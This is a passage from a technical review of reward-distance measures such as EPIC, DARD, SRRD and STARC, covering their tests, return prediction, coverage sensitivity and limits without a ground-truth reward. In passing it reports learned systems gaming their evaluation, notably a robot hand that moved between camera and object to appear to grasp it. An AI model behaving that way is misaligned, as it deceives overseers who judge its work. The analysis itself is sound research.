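ERC's narrow confidence interval means that more data would only confirm its wrong answer. NPEC's error comes from its unreliable search, which took twice as long as training the policies. (The main text of the paper gives an even longer time for NPEC, 31 hours.)

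Testing a distance measure only on equivalent pairs is not enough, because a measure that always gave 0 would pass. Pairs that should be far apart are harder to score, since theory seldom gives their exact distance. On the small grid, where both measures can be computed without sampling error, the NPEC distances between a reward called Penalty and all the others were between 0.98 and 1.0, while the EPIC distances ranged from 0.66 to 1.0. EPIC therefore distinguishes these rewards better, but nobody knows the correct distances. For the simulated robots HalfCheetah and Hopper, Gleave and colleagues judged the distances by their own intuitions.

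Wulfe and colleagues repeated the shaping test in Bouncing Balls and Reacher. The DARD and EPIC distances between the true reward and a shaped copy were both 0. The Pearson distance without canonicalisation was 0.64 in Bouncing Balls and 0.37 in Reacher on data from random actions, so the shaping was strong enough to affect a distance that doesn't correct for it.

STARC did worse when its values had to be estimated. Skalse and colleagues used the VAL canonicalisation to compare the true reward in Reacher with four others. They did not halve the L2 distance, so it ranges from 0 to 2. The last column converts each estimated distance d into the cosine of the angle between the two canonical rewards, 1 − d²/2. The cosine is 1 for rewards in the same direction, 0 for unrelated rewards and −1 for opposite rewards.

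| Compared with the true reward | Correct distance | Estimate | Implied cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaped copy | 0 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Reward with a second, less important target | Unknown | 1.26 | 0.21 |
| Random reward | About 1.41 | 1.38 | 0.05 |
| Exact opposite | 2 | 1.71 | −0.46 |

The order is right, and Skalse and colleagues argue that the inflated values are not a fundamental problem for ranking. But these rewards are very different. The noise moved the measured distances for both the shaped copy and the exact opposite about halfway towards the value for an unrelated reward, and errors of that size could easily hide the difference between two fairly good learned rewards. The problem would be worse for an evaluator judging only one reward, because a perfect reward would appear to be 0.90 from the truth.

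Nyanhongo and colleagues ran SRRD's known-answer tests with missing transitions, repeating them 200 times at each level of data. Every pair of rewards in these tests was equivalent, so the tests could not show whether SRRD distinguishes rewards that are not equivalent.

### Predicting returns with EPIC

A distance can pass every known-answer test and still say little about behaviour. Gleave and colleagues therefore compared distances with returns in Point Maze, where an agent has to get round a wall to reach a goal. They learned four rewards from artificial data generated with the true reward:

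- The regression model is a network fitted directly to values of the true reward.
- The preference model is a network fitted to comparisons of five-step trajectories, labelled according to the true reward.
- The two AIRL models come from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which learns a reward and a policy together from an expert's demonstrations. One model sees only the state and the other sees the state and the action.

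They then trained new policies on each reward, with nine runs in the original maze and nine in a maze with the wall moved. A policy from the original maze would run into the moved wall. They scored every policy with the true reward, where returns closer to zero are better. "Mixture" data come from an agent that switches between expert and random behaviour.

| Reward | EPIC, random data | EPIC, expert data | EPIC, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, changed maze |
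|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preference | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The distances clearly separate the two rewards that work from the two that don't, and the separation holds in the changed maze, which was not used to learn the rewards or measure the distances. Gleave and colleagues also measured distance and regret repeatedly during reward model training and found that the two rose and fell together.

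The AIRL results illustrate what direct evaluation can add. The policies AIRL learned alongside its rewards did well in the original maze, with returns of −5.43 and −5.05. An evaluator who looked only at those policies would have accepted both rewards, but new policies trained on the same rewards failed. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards are reasonable for the transitions that AIRL's own policies make, but not for those that a policy makes early in training.

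EPIC distance does not predict which of the two good rewards, the regression model or the preference model, leads to higher returns. The regression model always has the smaller EPIC distance to the true reward, but the returns in the original maze are too similar to rank, and in the changed maze the preference model does better. Policies trained on the preference model there also earn higher returns than policies trained on the true reward, with 95% confidence intervals that do not overlap. The experiment is therefore good evidence that EPIC can distinguish a sound reward from a very poor one, though it covers only four learned rewards in one task.

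It also does not show that EPIC predicts returns better than the simpler distances, ERC and NPEC, because all three rank the four learned rewards in the same order on random data. The evidence for preferring EPIC comes from the known-answer and stability tests.

Returns can also vary between laboratories. Wulfe and colleagues trained a regression model in the same maze, with EPIC distances similar to or smaller than those in the original study by Gleave and colleagues. But the resulting policies had a return of −8.02, against −4.73 for the true reward. This loss of 3.3 compares with 0.3 in the original study. Wulfe and colleagues report that they could not exactly reproduce the earlier returns.

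### Predicting returns with DARD

Wulfe and colleagues ran their main predictive tests in Bouncing Balls and Reacher, averaging over five runs of the whole procedure, from data collection to policy training. They fitted two regression models to a shaped version of the true reward, one on ordinary transitions and one on the shuffled transitions that EPIC uses. The distances below are for data from random actions:

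| Reward | Balls: DARD | Balls: EPIC | Balls: return | Reacher: DARD | Reacher: EPIC | Reacher: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 9.6 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Shaped copy | 0 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
| Shaped copy with noise on impossible transitions | 0 | 0.642 | 12.2 | 0 | 0.529 | 83.4 |
| Regression, shuffled data | 0.012 | 0.014 | 11.9 | 0.031 | 0.027 | 80.4 |
| Regression, ordinary data | 0.028 | 0.690 | 12.0 | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
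| Preference | 0.110 | 0.697 | 10.8 | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

In Reacher, EPIC places the preference model closer to the ground-truth reward than the regression model, although policies trained with the preference model have a return of 32.8, compared with 82.3 for the regression model. DARD correctly places the regression model closer. EPIC's two distances differ by only about 1.5 standard errors, so it fails to separate the models rather than clearly ranking them in the wrong order. DARD's distances differ by almost five standard errors. The pattern is the same on expert data, where the distances for the preference and regression models are 0.170 and 0.175 under EPIC, and 0.251 and 0.184 under DARD.

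DARD's ranking of rewards is more informative than the size of its distances. In Reacher, a DARD distance of 0.050 came with no loss of return, while a distance of 0.064 came with a 60% loss. An evaluator with a single reward at a DARD distance of 0.06 would not know whether to accept it.

Surprisingly, the true reward produced the worst policies in Bouncing Balls, even though its distance from itself is 0. The table lists a return of 9.6 for it, compared with 12.0 for its shaped copy. The shaped copy also rewards progress towards the goal, so the agent learned more from it in the fixed 8 million training steps. The regression models had the same advantage because they imitated the shaped copy.

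Return therefore depends on both how good a reward is and how easy it is to learn from, which is why the rollout method produces false negatives. EPIC and DARD deliberately ignore shaping, which affects only the ease of learning. No distance could have predicted the returns in Bouncing Balls perfectly, because it would have had to place the true reward further from itself than from its copies. A fairer comparison leaves out the unshaped true reward. DARD then does well, since the only reward with a clearly lower return is also the furthest from the true reward.

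The same problem arose in a larger experiment, where Wulfe and colleagues generated 128 rewards for Reacher. Each was a randomly weighted sum of a penalty for distance from the goal, a penalty for large actions and a bonus for reaching the goal. Smaller DARD distances generally went with higher returns. Much of this pattern came from the sign of the bonus, since an agent that loses points at the goal learns to avoid it. A difference in sign is easy to detect, and the experiment did not compare DARD with EPIC.

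Some of the 128 rewards had a small distance but a low return. Most of these combined a large bonus with a very small penalty for distance from the goal, which gave the agent little guidance before it reached the goal. Wulfe and colleagues knew from earlier experiments that such policies succeed with more training, so the low return was misleading and the small distance was correct. Other rewards had a high return but a large distance when the distance was computed on random data. They hardly penalised large actions, so the agent rushed to the goal, paid a heavy penalty under the true reward for a few steps, and then stayed almost still. Random data contain many large actions, so the distance exaggerated the importance of this difference in penalties.

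### Predicting regret with STARC

Skalse and colleagues avoided most of the trouble with policy training by using small random tasks, with 32 states and 4 actions, that planning algorithms can solve exactly. They generated 49,152 pairs of rewards and calculated how well 223 measures correlated with regret, expressed as a share of the available return. Most of the measures combined a canonicalisation function, a way of normalising its result and a way of measuring distance.

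| Measure | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
| VAL with L2 norms | 0.856 |
| VAL with L1 norms | 0.873 |
| EPIC's canonicalisation with poorly matched norms | 0.052 |

The L1 norm adds up absolute values instead of squares. Eight of the ten best measures used VAL. With the other two choices held fixed, VAL beat EPIC's canonicalisation in 40 of 42 combinations. The last row of the table shows that a good canonicalisation is not enough. The measure in that row normalises by the largest value after weighting each transition by its probability, then measures distance by the largest unweighted difference.

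This is the broadest predictive test of any reward distance, but a correlation of 0.856 leaves about 27% of the variation in regret unexplained, compared with about 39% for EPIC. Nyanhongo and colleagues describe the improvement as marginal and object to how much work it takes to estimate state values for VAL. They left STARC out of their experiments, so the two papers don't show how STARC compares with SRRD.

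The design also favoured VAL because most transitions in the random tasks were impossible, and the standard versions of EPIC and DARD gave impossible transitions the same weight as possible ones. Wulfe and colleagues had tested DARD on transitions from the environment. A simpler version of VAL, which removes shaping but not S'-redistribution, could match the full version when the norms gave impossible transitions no weight. Some of VAL's advantage may therefore come from ignoring impossible transitions, which an evaluator can also do by choosing the coverage distribution.

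The second advantage is that the state values were exact, unlike the estimates in Reacher. The high correlation was found with the exact measure in small tasks, and Skalse and colleagues call their experiments indicative but not conclusive about which STARC distance is best.

### Changing the coverage distribution

The Point Maze table also tests how stable each distance is when the data changes. EPIC's distance for each learned reward changes by less than a factor of two between random, expert and mixture data, and the ranking of the rewards stays the same. NPEC and ERC vary more. On random data, NPEC places the state-only AIRL reward 96 times as far from the ground-truth reward as the preference model, but only twice as far on expert data. For ERC, the same ratio falls from 22 to about 1.5.

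Gleave and colleagues then tried four deliberately bad coverage distributions. Two drew states and next states independently, which produces impossible jumps. A third, called Jail, confined the agent to a small square that did not include the goal, and the fourth used a policy that went to the corner opposite the goal. EPIC's ranking did not change under the two distributions with impossible jumps. In Jail, the regression model's distance from the true reward was 0.71, about the same as that of the state-only AIRL reward, and the preference model was closest at 0.46. With the policy that went to the wrong corner, the two AIRL rewards swapped places in the ranking. The paper mentions only one change in EPIC's ranking, but its figures contain these two, as many as for NPEC.

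DARD ranked the learned rewards in the same order on random and expert data in both of its main environments, but the distances changed considerably. The ordinary regression model's distance rose from 0.050 to 0.184 in Reacher and fell from 0.028 to 0.013 in Bouncing Balls. DARD distances are therefore comparable only if they come from the same coverage distribution. Stable distances are not necessarily accurate either. EPIC's distances for the regression and preference models in Reacher hardly changed between random and expert data, but they were uninformative on both.

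Distances can also vary between samples from the same distribution. To measure this, Wulfe and colleagues drew 100 datasets of each size. DARD and EPIC varied about equally for true rewards with added noise. DARD varied less for the ordinary regression model, and EPIC varied less for the model trained on shuffled transitions. Each measure varies less when it is computed from the kind of transition on which the reward model was trained.

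### Mirage, a reward built to fool the measures

The hardest stability test in Point Maze is Mirage, a reward that Gleave and colleagues designed to make all three of their measures fail. It is identical to the true reward except near one "mirage" state, where it is higher than at the goal. This state is far from the start, on the other side of the wall, so an agent that acts at random rarely gets there. An expert is even less likely to visit it because it is not on the way to the goal.

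| Measure | Random data | Expert data | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 |
| NPEC | 0.0007 | 0.006 | 0.597 |
| ERC | 0.035 | Below 0.00001 | 0.166 |

On random data, EPIC puts Mirage closer to the true reward than any of the learned rewards. The 95% confidence interval for its distance is wide, from 0.003 to 0.035, because the distance depends on how many of the few visits to the mirage are in the sample. On expert data, Mirage is indistinguishable from the true reward. Yet policies trained on Mirage have a return of −30.4 in the original maze and −29.1 in the changed one, about as bad as with the worst AIRL reward.

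The fault shows up when EPIC is computed on the mixture data, in which the agent has a 5% chance at each step of switching between expert and random behaviour. The expert periods take the agent round the wall, and the random periods make it wander off the direct route, sometimes to the mirage. The resulting distance is 0.397, close to the 0.404 of the state-only AIRL reward. Gleave and colleagues take this as support for using data that broadly cover plausible transitions.

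An evaluator would not normally know which mixture is broad enough. Under all four distributions with bad coverage, EPIC placed Mirage within 0.05 of the ground-truth reward. Two of these included impossible jumps and spread widely over the maze, but they still gave the faulty region too little weight. The mixture would also miss a false peak in a place that neither the expert nor a wandering agent reaches.

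Mirage also shows an advantage of the rollout method. An agent in training searches for high reward, so it can find a false peak, while a fixed coverage distribution involves no such search. The rollout method would miss the problem if the agent never found the false peak, but in this case training a policy revealed an error that EPIC missed on two of the three main datasets.

### Recognising agents by their rewards

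Nyanhongo and colleagues tested whether a distance could identify the agent behind a reward. They created several agents with different behaviour and collected several sets of trajectories from each. They then obtained a reward for every set, using a hand-written formula, a game score or inverse reinforcement learning. A k-nearest-neighbours classifier predicted the agent behind each reward in a test set by finding the k most similar rewards in the training set and choosing the agent that appeared most often among them. Its accuracy therefore depends on how the distance measures similarity.

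The researchers used 70% of the rewards for training and repeated the experiment 200 times. They covered seven domains: the grid, Bouncing Balls, a drone battle, the video games StarCraft II and Montezuma's Revenge, a set of robot manipulation tasks called Robomimic, and the hospital records in MIMIC-IV. In each domain they tried hand-written rewards and three methods of inverse reinforcement learning, which makes 28 cases. Averaged over the seven domains, the percentages of correct answers are:

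| Source of rewards | No canonicalisation | EPIC | DARD | SRRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 63.9 | 65.4 | 66.1 | 70.9 |
| Maximum entropy | 63.9 | 67.2 | 67.0 | 70.4 |
| AIRL | 71.3 | 73.7 | 74.1 | 77.2 |
| Preferential trajectory | 69.9 | 73.1 | 72.8 | 76.0 |

SRRD had the highest accuracy in 23 of the 28 cases. By the researchers' significance tests, it beat EPIC in 22 cases and DARD in 24. Its largest lead was in the drone battle with preferential-trajectory rewards, where it reached 78.3%, compared with 65.1% for DARD, the next best. No measure exceeded 63.3% on the hospital data.

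These results answer the objection that SRRD might give small distances to everything, because such a measure could not tell agents apart. The settings are also much more varied than the mazes and robot arms of the other studies. But SRRD's lead is largest for the hand-written rewards, to which the researchers had added random potential shaping in three domains. SRRD is designed to remove that shaping. The Pearson distance without canonicalisation identified the agent in about two thirds of cases, so most of the information was available without SRRD.

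The test has no true reward for comparison, so it cannot show whether a smaller SRRD distance means a better reward. Two rewards learned from the same agent may be similar because they share the same mistakes. That similarity would help the classifier but mislead someone trying to find out what the agent wants. Neither this experiment nor the one with missing transitions compared SRRD distances with the returns of trained policies.

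### The circularity of validation

Researchers can test whether a distance predicts returns only if they know the true reward and can train policies successfully. In that case, they can also train a policy and measure its return, so the distance mainly saves time or helps them spot problems in other environments. A distance would be most valuable where the true reward is unknown or training is too dangerous, but researchers can't check its predictions the same way there. Success in Point Maze or Reacher therefore supports using it in those settings only by extrapolation.

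The extrapolation is larger than it first appears, because the predictive tests used the true reward at every stage. They used it to label the data for the regression and preference models and to train the experts who provided demonstrations and coverage data. They also measured distances from it and used it to calculate returns. Real people make mistakes that such data do not contain. They may contradict themselves, overlook something outside the picture, or consistently misjudge a kind of situation they find difficult. The classification experiment did use human demonstrations, in Robomimic and Montezuma's Revenge, but it did not measure reward quality.

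Circularity also affects what researchers conclude when distance and return disagree. In Bouncing Balls, Wulfe and colleagues trusted the distance and attributed the true reward's low return to its lack of shaping. In Reacher, they trusted the return of 32.8 and concluded that EPIC had misjudged the preference model. Both readings are reasonable, but only the first is certain, because the true reward is correct by definition. Some of the 128 random rewards in Reacher had low returns only because training was too short, and the preference model's return may have been low for the same reason. If the true reward were unknown, an evaluator would have even less evidence for deciding whether to trust the distance or the return.

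People routinely calibrate instruments on known cases before using them on unknown ones, and these tests can be defended the same way when the new cases resemble the old. The small random tasks of Skalse and colleagues also reduce the circularity, since exact planning removes the doubt about policy training. The regret bounds hold beyond the tested tasks, but they are too loose to predict how much regret a distance of 0.1 will produce.

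Known-answer tests are the easiest to reuse because they need neither a true reward nor a trained policy. Before using a distance, an evaluator can add random potential shaping to the learned reward and measure the distance between the original and shaped versions. The correct distance is 0, so a result of 0.90, as in Reacher with VAL, means the estimate is not good enough for that task. A result near 0 shows that the calculation works on the available data, but not that a smaller distance will lead to better behaviour.

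The predictive tests also left out the case evaluators are most likely to face, in which the reference is slightly wrong. By the triangle inequality, a reference at distance e from the truth can change the distance to any learned reward by up to e, so it is certain to rank two rewards correctly only if their distances from the truth differ by more than 2e. On random data in Point Maze, these distances differ by 0.50 for the preference model and the better AIRL reward, so any reference within 0.25 of the truth would rank them correctly. They differ by only 0.033 for the regression and preference models, so ranking those two with certainty would require a reference within about 0.016 of the truth, which is more accurate than any of the four rewards that Gleave and colleagues learned.

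## What a ground-truth reward is and when an evaluator has one

In most simulated tasks, the ground-truth reward is a short program that comes with the task. For a household robot or a chatbot, it may be a model fitted to a lot of human data, or an ideal that nobody has written down. Researchers use the same term for all of these, although an evaluator can trust some much more than others.

### Four things researchers call ground truth

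The clearest case of a ground-truth reward is one programmed into a benchmark. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) uses Atari games as test tasks, with a reward of 1 when the player scores a point and 0 otherwise. This rule is correct by definition if the evaluator is only testing whether a learning method can recover it. A programmed reward may still be a poor statement of what its designers wanted, since many such rewards contain extra terms that help an agent learn.

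An oracle is a program that answers questions in place of a person, usually by consulting a programmed reward. Gleave and colleagues used one to produce the training data for all their learned rewards. An oracle can imitate some human failings. The one in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (Jenner and Gleave, 2022) sometimes chose the worse of two trajectories, more often when the two were close. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025), participants picked reward functions to suit a domain expert, whose ranking of 12 trajectories actually came from a program that counted the time steps in which a simulated animal was not hungry.

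A proxy is a reward model fitted to more or better data than the rewards it is used to grade. Gleave and colleagues suggest that benchmark makers could train one on a large set of human data. Other researchers could then use it to grade rewards learned from smaller or different data sets.

Finally, the intended reward represents what a person or group really wants. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) notes that the usual description of RLHF assumes such a reward exists inside the person giving feedback. Evaluators can observe only what people approve of, and people sometimes approve of things that are bad for them or that they have misunderstood. In one case the paper describes, researchers trained a robot hand to grasp an object, using judgements from people who saw only flat images. The hand learned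 to move between the viewer and the object, because the judges could not tell this from grasping. In another, people checking machine-written summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, although they had unlimited time. Collecting more judgements of the same kind would make the record of approval more precise but no closer to the intended reward.

### What each measure requires

All four direct measures need a reference, and each also needs some information about the task:

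| Requirement | EPIC | DARD | SRRD | STARC (with VAL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward values for single transitions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reward values for impossible transitions | Yes | Some, close to possible ones | Only in the exact version | No |
| Transition model | No | Yes | Only in the exact version | Yes |
| Simulator | No | Optional, as the transition model | No | Optional, for averaging over next states |
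| Estimated state values | No | No | No | Yes |
| Discount factor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The sampled version of SRRD needs the least, because it works from a list of observed transitions and their rewards. The discount factor is easy to overlook because it is a known setting in a simulation. But Nyanhongo and colleagues had to tune it when they used SRRD to recognise agents, because they did not know which discount factor any shaping in the rewards had used. A person's discount factor is even harder to determine.

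The first row of the table rules out most human references. Someone who knows exactly what they want from a household robot still cannot say whether moving its arm two centimetres to the left is worth 0.3 or 0.4. Casper and colleagues report that people are often unsure how to put a number on success. Scoring examples takes more effort than comparing two of them, and the scores vary between people and with the order of the examples. The people who know most about a task may also know little about reinforcement learning. Muslimani and colleagues describe experts who can state preferences, constraints or desired outcomes but need an engineer to turn these into a reward function.

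The amount of labelling is also a problem. EPIC's quick run on PointMass looked up about 17 million reward values, which would take a person 197 days without a break at one value per second. SRRD could use far fewer in a small task. At ten seconds per move, a person could label every possible move in the 10 × 10 grid in about an hour. But for a task that small, someone could probably write the reward function instead.

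Hand-labelled numbers can also contain shaping. Jenner and Gleave point out that people tend to reward partial progress. If a rater gives 2 points when the agent gets closer to a goal and subtracts 2 when it retreats, the effect is close to potential shaping, which all four measures are designed to ignore. If the rater forgets to subtract the points, the result is something like reward B from the two-state task, whose unpenalised bonus made the agent run back and forth.

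### The argument against grading rewards by distance

These requirements lead to a simple argument against using the measures to grade learned rewards:

1. EPIC, DARD, SRRD and STARC all measure the distance between two rewards.
2. A small distance shows that a learned reward is good only if the reference is good.
3. People use reward learning mainly for tasks where nobody can write down a correct reward.
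4. The measures therefore cannot grade most of the rewards that need grading.

The two-state task illustrates the second premise. Suppose an evaluator mistakenly uses B as the reference. A learned reward identical to B gets an EPIC distance of 0, while the correct reward R gets 0.35, so the evaluator would reject R in favor of the faulty reward.

People who developed these measures accept much of this argument. In the paper that introduced EPIC, Gleave and colleagues write that comparison with a ground-truth reward is "rarely possible outside of benchmarks". Gleave also co-wrote two later papers that make the point more strongly. In one, Michaud and colleagues conclude that EPIC alone reveals little about how accurate learned rewards are in the real world. In the other, Jenner and Gleave say that EPIC cannot show whether any of several learned rewards is correct. Casper and colleagues call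 direct evaluation impossible in most cases for the same reason, and Muslimani and colleagues say that the need for a ground truth limits the use of EPIC and DARD in designing rewards.

The third premise has exceptions, because a reward can be easy to write but hard to compute outside a laboratory. Kim, Heo and colleagues (2025) observe in *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* that hand-written rewards for robots often depend on motion trackers, touch sensors or exact information about objects. A laboratory with this equipment can use such a reward to grade one learned from camera images. The learned reward can then be used in places without the equipment, although it has been graded only under laboratory conditions. This helps with furniture assembly, but not with driving among pedestrians or giving someone advice, where extra sensors would not reveal what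 the reward should be.

Going back to rollouts solves only part of the problem. People can judge a trained agent by watching it, so they don't need a reference function or have to supply numbers. But Casper and colleagues point out that human approval is then both the training signal and the test. If judges cannot see during training that the robot hand is missing the object, they will make the same mistake when they evaluate the finished policy.

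### Benchmarks grade methods

One reply to the argument is that evaluators can grade the learning method instead of the deployed reward. They run the method on tasks with programmed rewards and measure how closely it recovers them. If it does well on many such tasks, they have some reason to trust it on a task without a known reward. Skalse and colleagues have this use in mind when they describe evaluating a reward learning method as comparing the learned reward with the true one.

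The reply is reasonable, but success on a benchmark supports trust only if the new task resembles the benchmark in the ways that matter to the method. Michaud and colleagues found a difference of this kind in the Atari game Seaquest. They trained a reward model on screen images and true rewards, then looked for the parts of the screen that most affected its output. The score display was the most consistently important. The displayed score changes at the moment the game pays a reward, so the model could predict rewards by detecting a change in the digits, without learning what the submarine has to do to earn them. In Breakout the display changes one step too late to be useful, and the model relied mainly on the position of the ball.

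On Seaquest, a method could learn a reward a very small distance from the ground-truth reward by reading the on-screen score, which a kitchen or hospital doesn't have. Michaud and colleagues recommend removing the score from the screen when testing reward learning on Atari games, but other such clues may be harder to notice.

Failure on a benchmark is more informative than success. A method that cannot recover a simple programmed reward from an oracle's error-free labels is unlikely to recover a complicated one from human judgements, so evaluators can use benchmarks to rule out bad methods even when success does not show that a method is good.

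### Proxies and the triangle inequality

Gleave and colleagues also propose using a proxy when the true reward is expensive to evaluate. The evaluator queries the true reward R a limited number of times and fits a proxy P to the answers. If the distance between R and P is at most ε, the triangle inequality gives

D(R̂, R) ≤ D(R̂, P) + ε

for any learned reward R̂. With ε = 0.05 and a measured distance of 0.10, as in the earlier example, the upper limit is 0.15. The same inequality also gives a lower limit of 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05. After paying once for the proxy, the evaluator can grade any number of learned rewards cheaply.

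The evaluation depends on ε, the distance between the proxy and the true reward, so someone has to establish it. This is possible in the case that Gleave and colleagues describe, because the true reward exists and can be queried. It might be a slow physics simulation or a panel of specialists whose judgement everyone accepts. The evaluator can hold out some of the answers and use them to estimate ε. An ε of 0.05 is demanding, since it requires a correlation of 0.995 between the two canonical rewards.

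If an evaluator cannot query the true reward, no amount of data will reveal ε. A proxy trained on a million human choices can still have a systematic error. Casper and colleagues give an example with two options. Evaluators always judge A to be worth 1. They judge B to be worth 10 in 40% of cases, but overlook its merits in the other 60% and judge it worthless. B has the higher average value, at 4, but A wins 60% of the comparisons. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these choices gives A the higher reward, by ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. More comparisons would make this estimate more precise but would not correct the order.

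Comparing rewards with a proxy also favours those that share its mistakes. With ε = 0.05, a perfect learned reward could be 0.05 from the proxy, while a copy of the proxy would be at distance 0. A plan that Wulfe and colleagues suggest for choosing between inverse reinforcement learning algorithms can have this problem. Experts label the rewards in a small set of demonstrations by hand, and the evaluator fits a benchmark reward to their labels. Each algorithm learns its own reward from a much larger set of unlabelled demonstrations, and the evaluator prefers the one closest to the benchmark. This is sensible if the benchmark is more accurate than all the learned rewards. If an algorithm has learned a better reward from the larger data set, the comparison counts the improvement as an error.

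### Clusters of similar rewards

Without a reference reward, an evaluator can still compare the learned rewards with one another. Gleave and colleagues suggest clustering rewards that come from different methods or data. They argue that larger clusters are more likely to be correct, because several methods have arrived at a similar result.

Their Point Maze results show how this could work. Applying the triangle inequality to each model's distance from the true reward on random data shows that the regression and preference models were at most 0.105 apart, and the two models from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning at least 0.20 apart. An evaluator who knew only the distances between the models would have seen one close pair, and that pair did train good policies. But Mirage, the reward built to fool the measures, would have been within 0.053 of the regression model, so the evaluator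 would have grouped it with the good models.

Agreement between methods is good evidence only if they would have made different mistakes. Two models that learn from the same people will share those people's blind spots, and two models trained on Seaquest may both learn to rely on the score display. Casper and colleagues note that even separate annotators can make the same mistakes, such as preferring evasive answers when they are told to pick text that meets certain constraints. If there is a 20% chance that the labels are misleading, agreement among ten models trained on those labels does not reduce that chance.

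Gleave and colleagues see a second use for clusters. An evaluator could inspect one model closely and use EPIC's regret bound to extend the result to its neighbours. But the bound is loose, and separately trained neural networks are unlikely to be close enough for it to be informative in practice.

An evaluator can draw a firmer conclusion from disagreement between two learned rewards than from agreement. If the two are 0.6 apart, the triangle inequality implies that at least one is 0.3 or more from the ground-truth reward, whatever that reward is. The evaluator can therefore detect an error without a reference, but can't tell which reward is wrong.

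### Uses that need no ground truth

In several other uses, the reference does not have to be correct. The simplest is checking whether an engineer has changed the task by adding hints to a reward to speed up learning, which is called reward shaping. The original reward is the right reference even if it is a bad reward, because the check only tests whether the two rewards are equivalent. Muslimani and colleagues name this as the exception to their objection. The check is worth making because reward shaping is common in research on autonomous driving, according to a survey they cite, and a careless hint can lead a car to learn the wrong behavior.

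Wulfe and colleagues describe a similar check for a system already in use, whose operators keep collecting data and retraining the reward. To see whether a new version has moved too far from one that has worked well, the operators measure the distance between the two on the old version's validation data. They deploy the new version if the distance is small, but if it is large, they first examine the cases where the rewards differ. Unlike many proxies, the old version has a record in use that gives some reason to trust it.

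This check has two weak points. Operators often retrain because conditions have changed, and the old validation data may not include the new conditions. Small changes can also add up. Ten updates of 0.05 would each pass a limit of 0.1, yet the last version could be 0.5 from the first. Operators can avoid this by comparing every new version with the same trusted one.

An evaluator can also search a library of trained skills for one that suits a new task. If each skill has its own reward and the new task's reward is known, the skill with the closest reward is a natural starting point. Nyanhongo and colleagues' agent recognition needs no ground truth either, and they suggest applying the idea to past hockey games to study how players make decisions.

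They also propose a way to speed up inverse reinforcement learning. Many algorithms train a policy after each update to see whether the reward is still improving. An algorithm could skip some of this training when the distance between successive rewards becomes very small. However, a small distance shows only that the reward has stopped changing, and the reward could still be wrong.

### REDS: subtask labels as ground truth

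REDS, a method by Kim and colleagues, illustrates how much the choice of reference matters. It learns a reward for robots from videos of successful demonstrations. Someone first divides each video into subtasks, such as reaching for a door handle and then pulling it. Each moment gets the number of its subtask, and Kim and colleagues treat these numbers as the ground-truth reward. This makes labelling much easier, because an annotator only has to say which step the robot is on.

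The reward model has three training goals. The main one is to minimise the EPIC distance between its output and the subtask numbers. The second is to make the reward rise during each subtask, because the numbers alone give the robot no sign of progress until it reaches the next subtask. The third is to recognise the current subtask from video, so that the model needs no labels after training.

Kim and colleagues then used EPIC to evaluate the result on data the model had not seen. They worked with Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks, and with One Leg, a task from FurnitureBench in which a real robot attaches a leg to a table. The last column gives the smallest distance among the other learned rewards they tested:

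| Task | Reference | REDS | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door Open | Hand-written reward | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Push | Hand-written reward | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Peg Insert Side | Hand-written reward | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Sweep Into | Hand-written reward | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| One Leg | Subtask labels | 0.07 | 0.60 |

The distance of 0.07 for One Leg looks far better than the other figures, but REDS had trained on subtask labels and the alternatives had not. The result shows that REDS can reproduce such labels on new videos, but not that the labels are a good reward. Kim and colleagues also report that the model has trouble with subtle changes, such as the turning of the leg as it is screwed in, a weakness that the small distance does not reveal.

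Numbering the subtasks also arbitrarily treats every step as worth the same amount, and EPIC depends on the spacing of the rewards as well as their order. Suppose that a task has three subtasks of equal length. One annotator values them at 1, 2 and 3, and another values them at 1, 2 and 10 because they think only the last step really matters. They agree about the order, but the correlation between their values is 0.91 and the EPIC distance is 0.21, three times the distance that REDS achieved. Canonicalisation does not help, because it just subtracts a constant from rewards that depend only on the state of arrival.

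In the simulated tasks, REDS had not trained on the reference, so the test is more independent. The distances are large, corresponding to correlations of only 0.42 to 0.56. Yet in some tasks, agents trained with REDS succeeded more often than agents trained with the hand-written reward. One of these tasks was Push, which has the largest REDS distance in the table. The hand-written reward was evidently not the best reward for training an agent on Push, and a learned reward that matched it perfectly would have lost the advantage.

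The most convincing evidence for REDS is that the robot's average number of completed subtasks on One Leg rose from 1.10 to 2.45 after 150 practice episodes, while two other learned rewards produced gains of 0.15 or less. EPIC was still useful as a training goal, since agents did worse in two Meta-World tasks when Kim and colleagues replaced it with ordinary regression on the subtask numbers.

### Whether a single true reward exists

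In some cases, there may be no true reward to find. Much of reinforcement learning rests on the reward hypothesis, the idea that any goal or purpose can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of some reward. Casper and colleagues list several works that question it and argue that one reward function cannot represent a diverse society.

Conflict between people is the most familiar problem. Casper and colleagues cite studies of language models in which annotators agreed with one another, or with the researchers, on 63% to 77% of comparisons. A rough calculation relates these figures to reward distances. If two people's scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, they put a random pair of examples in the same order with probability

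½ + arcsin(ρ)/π.

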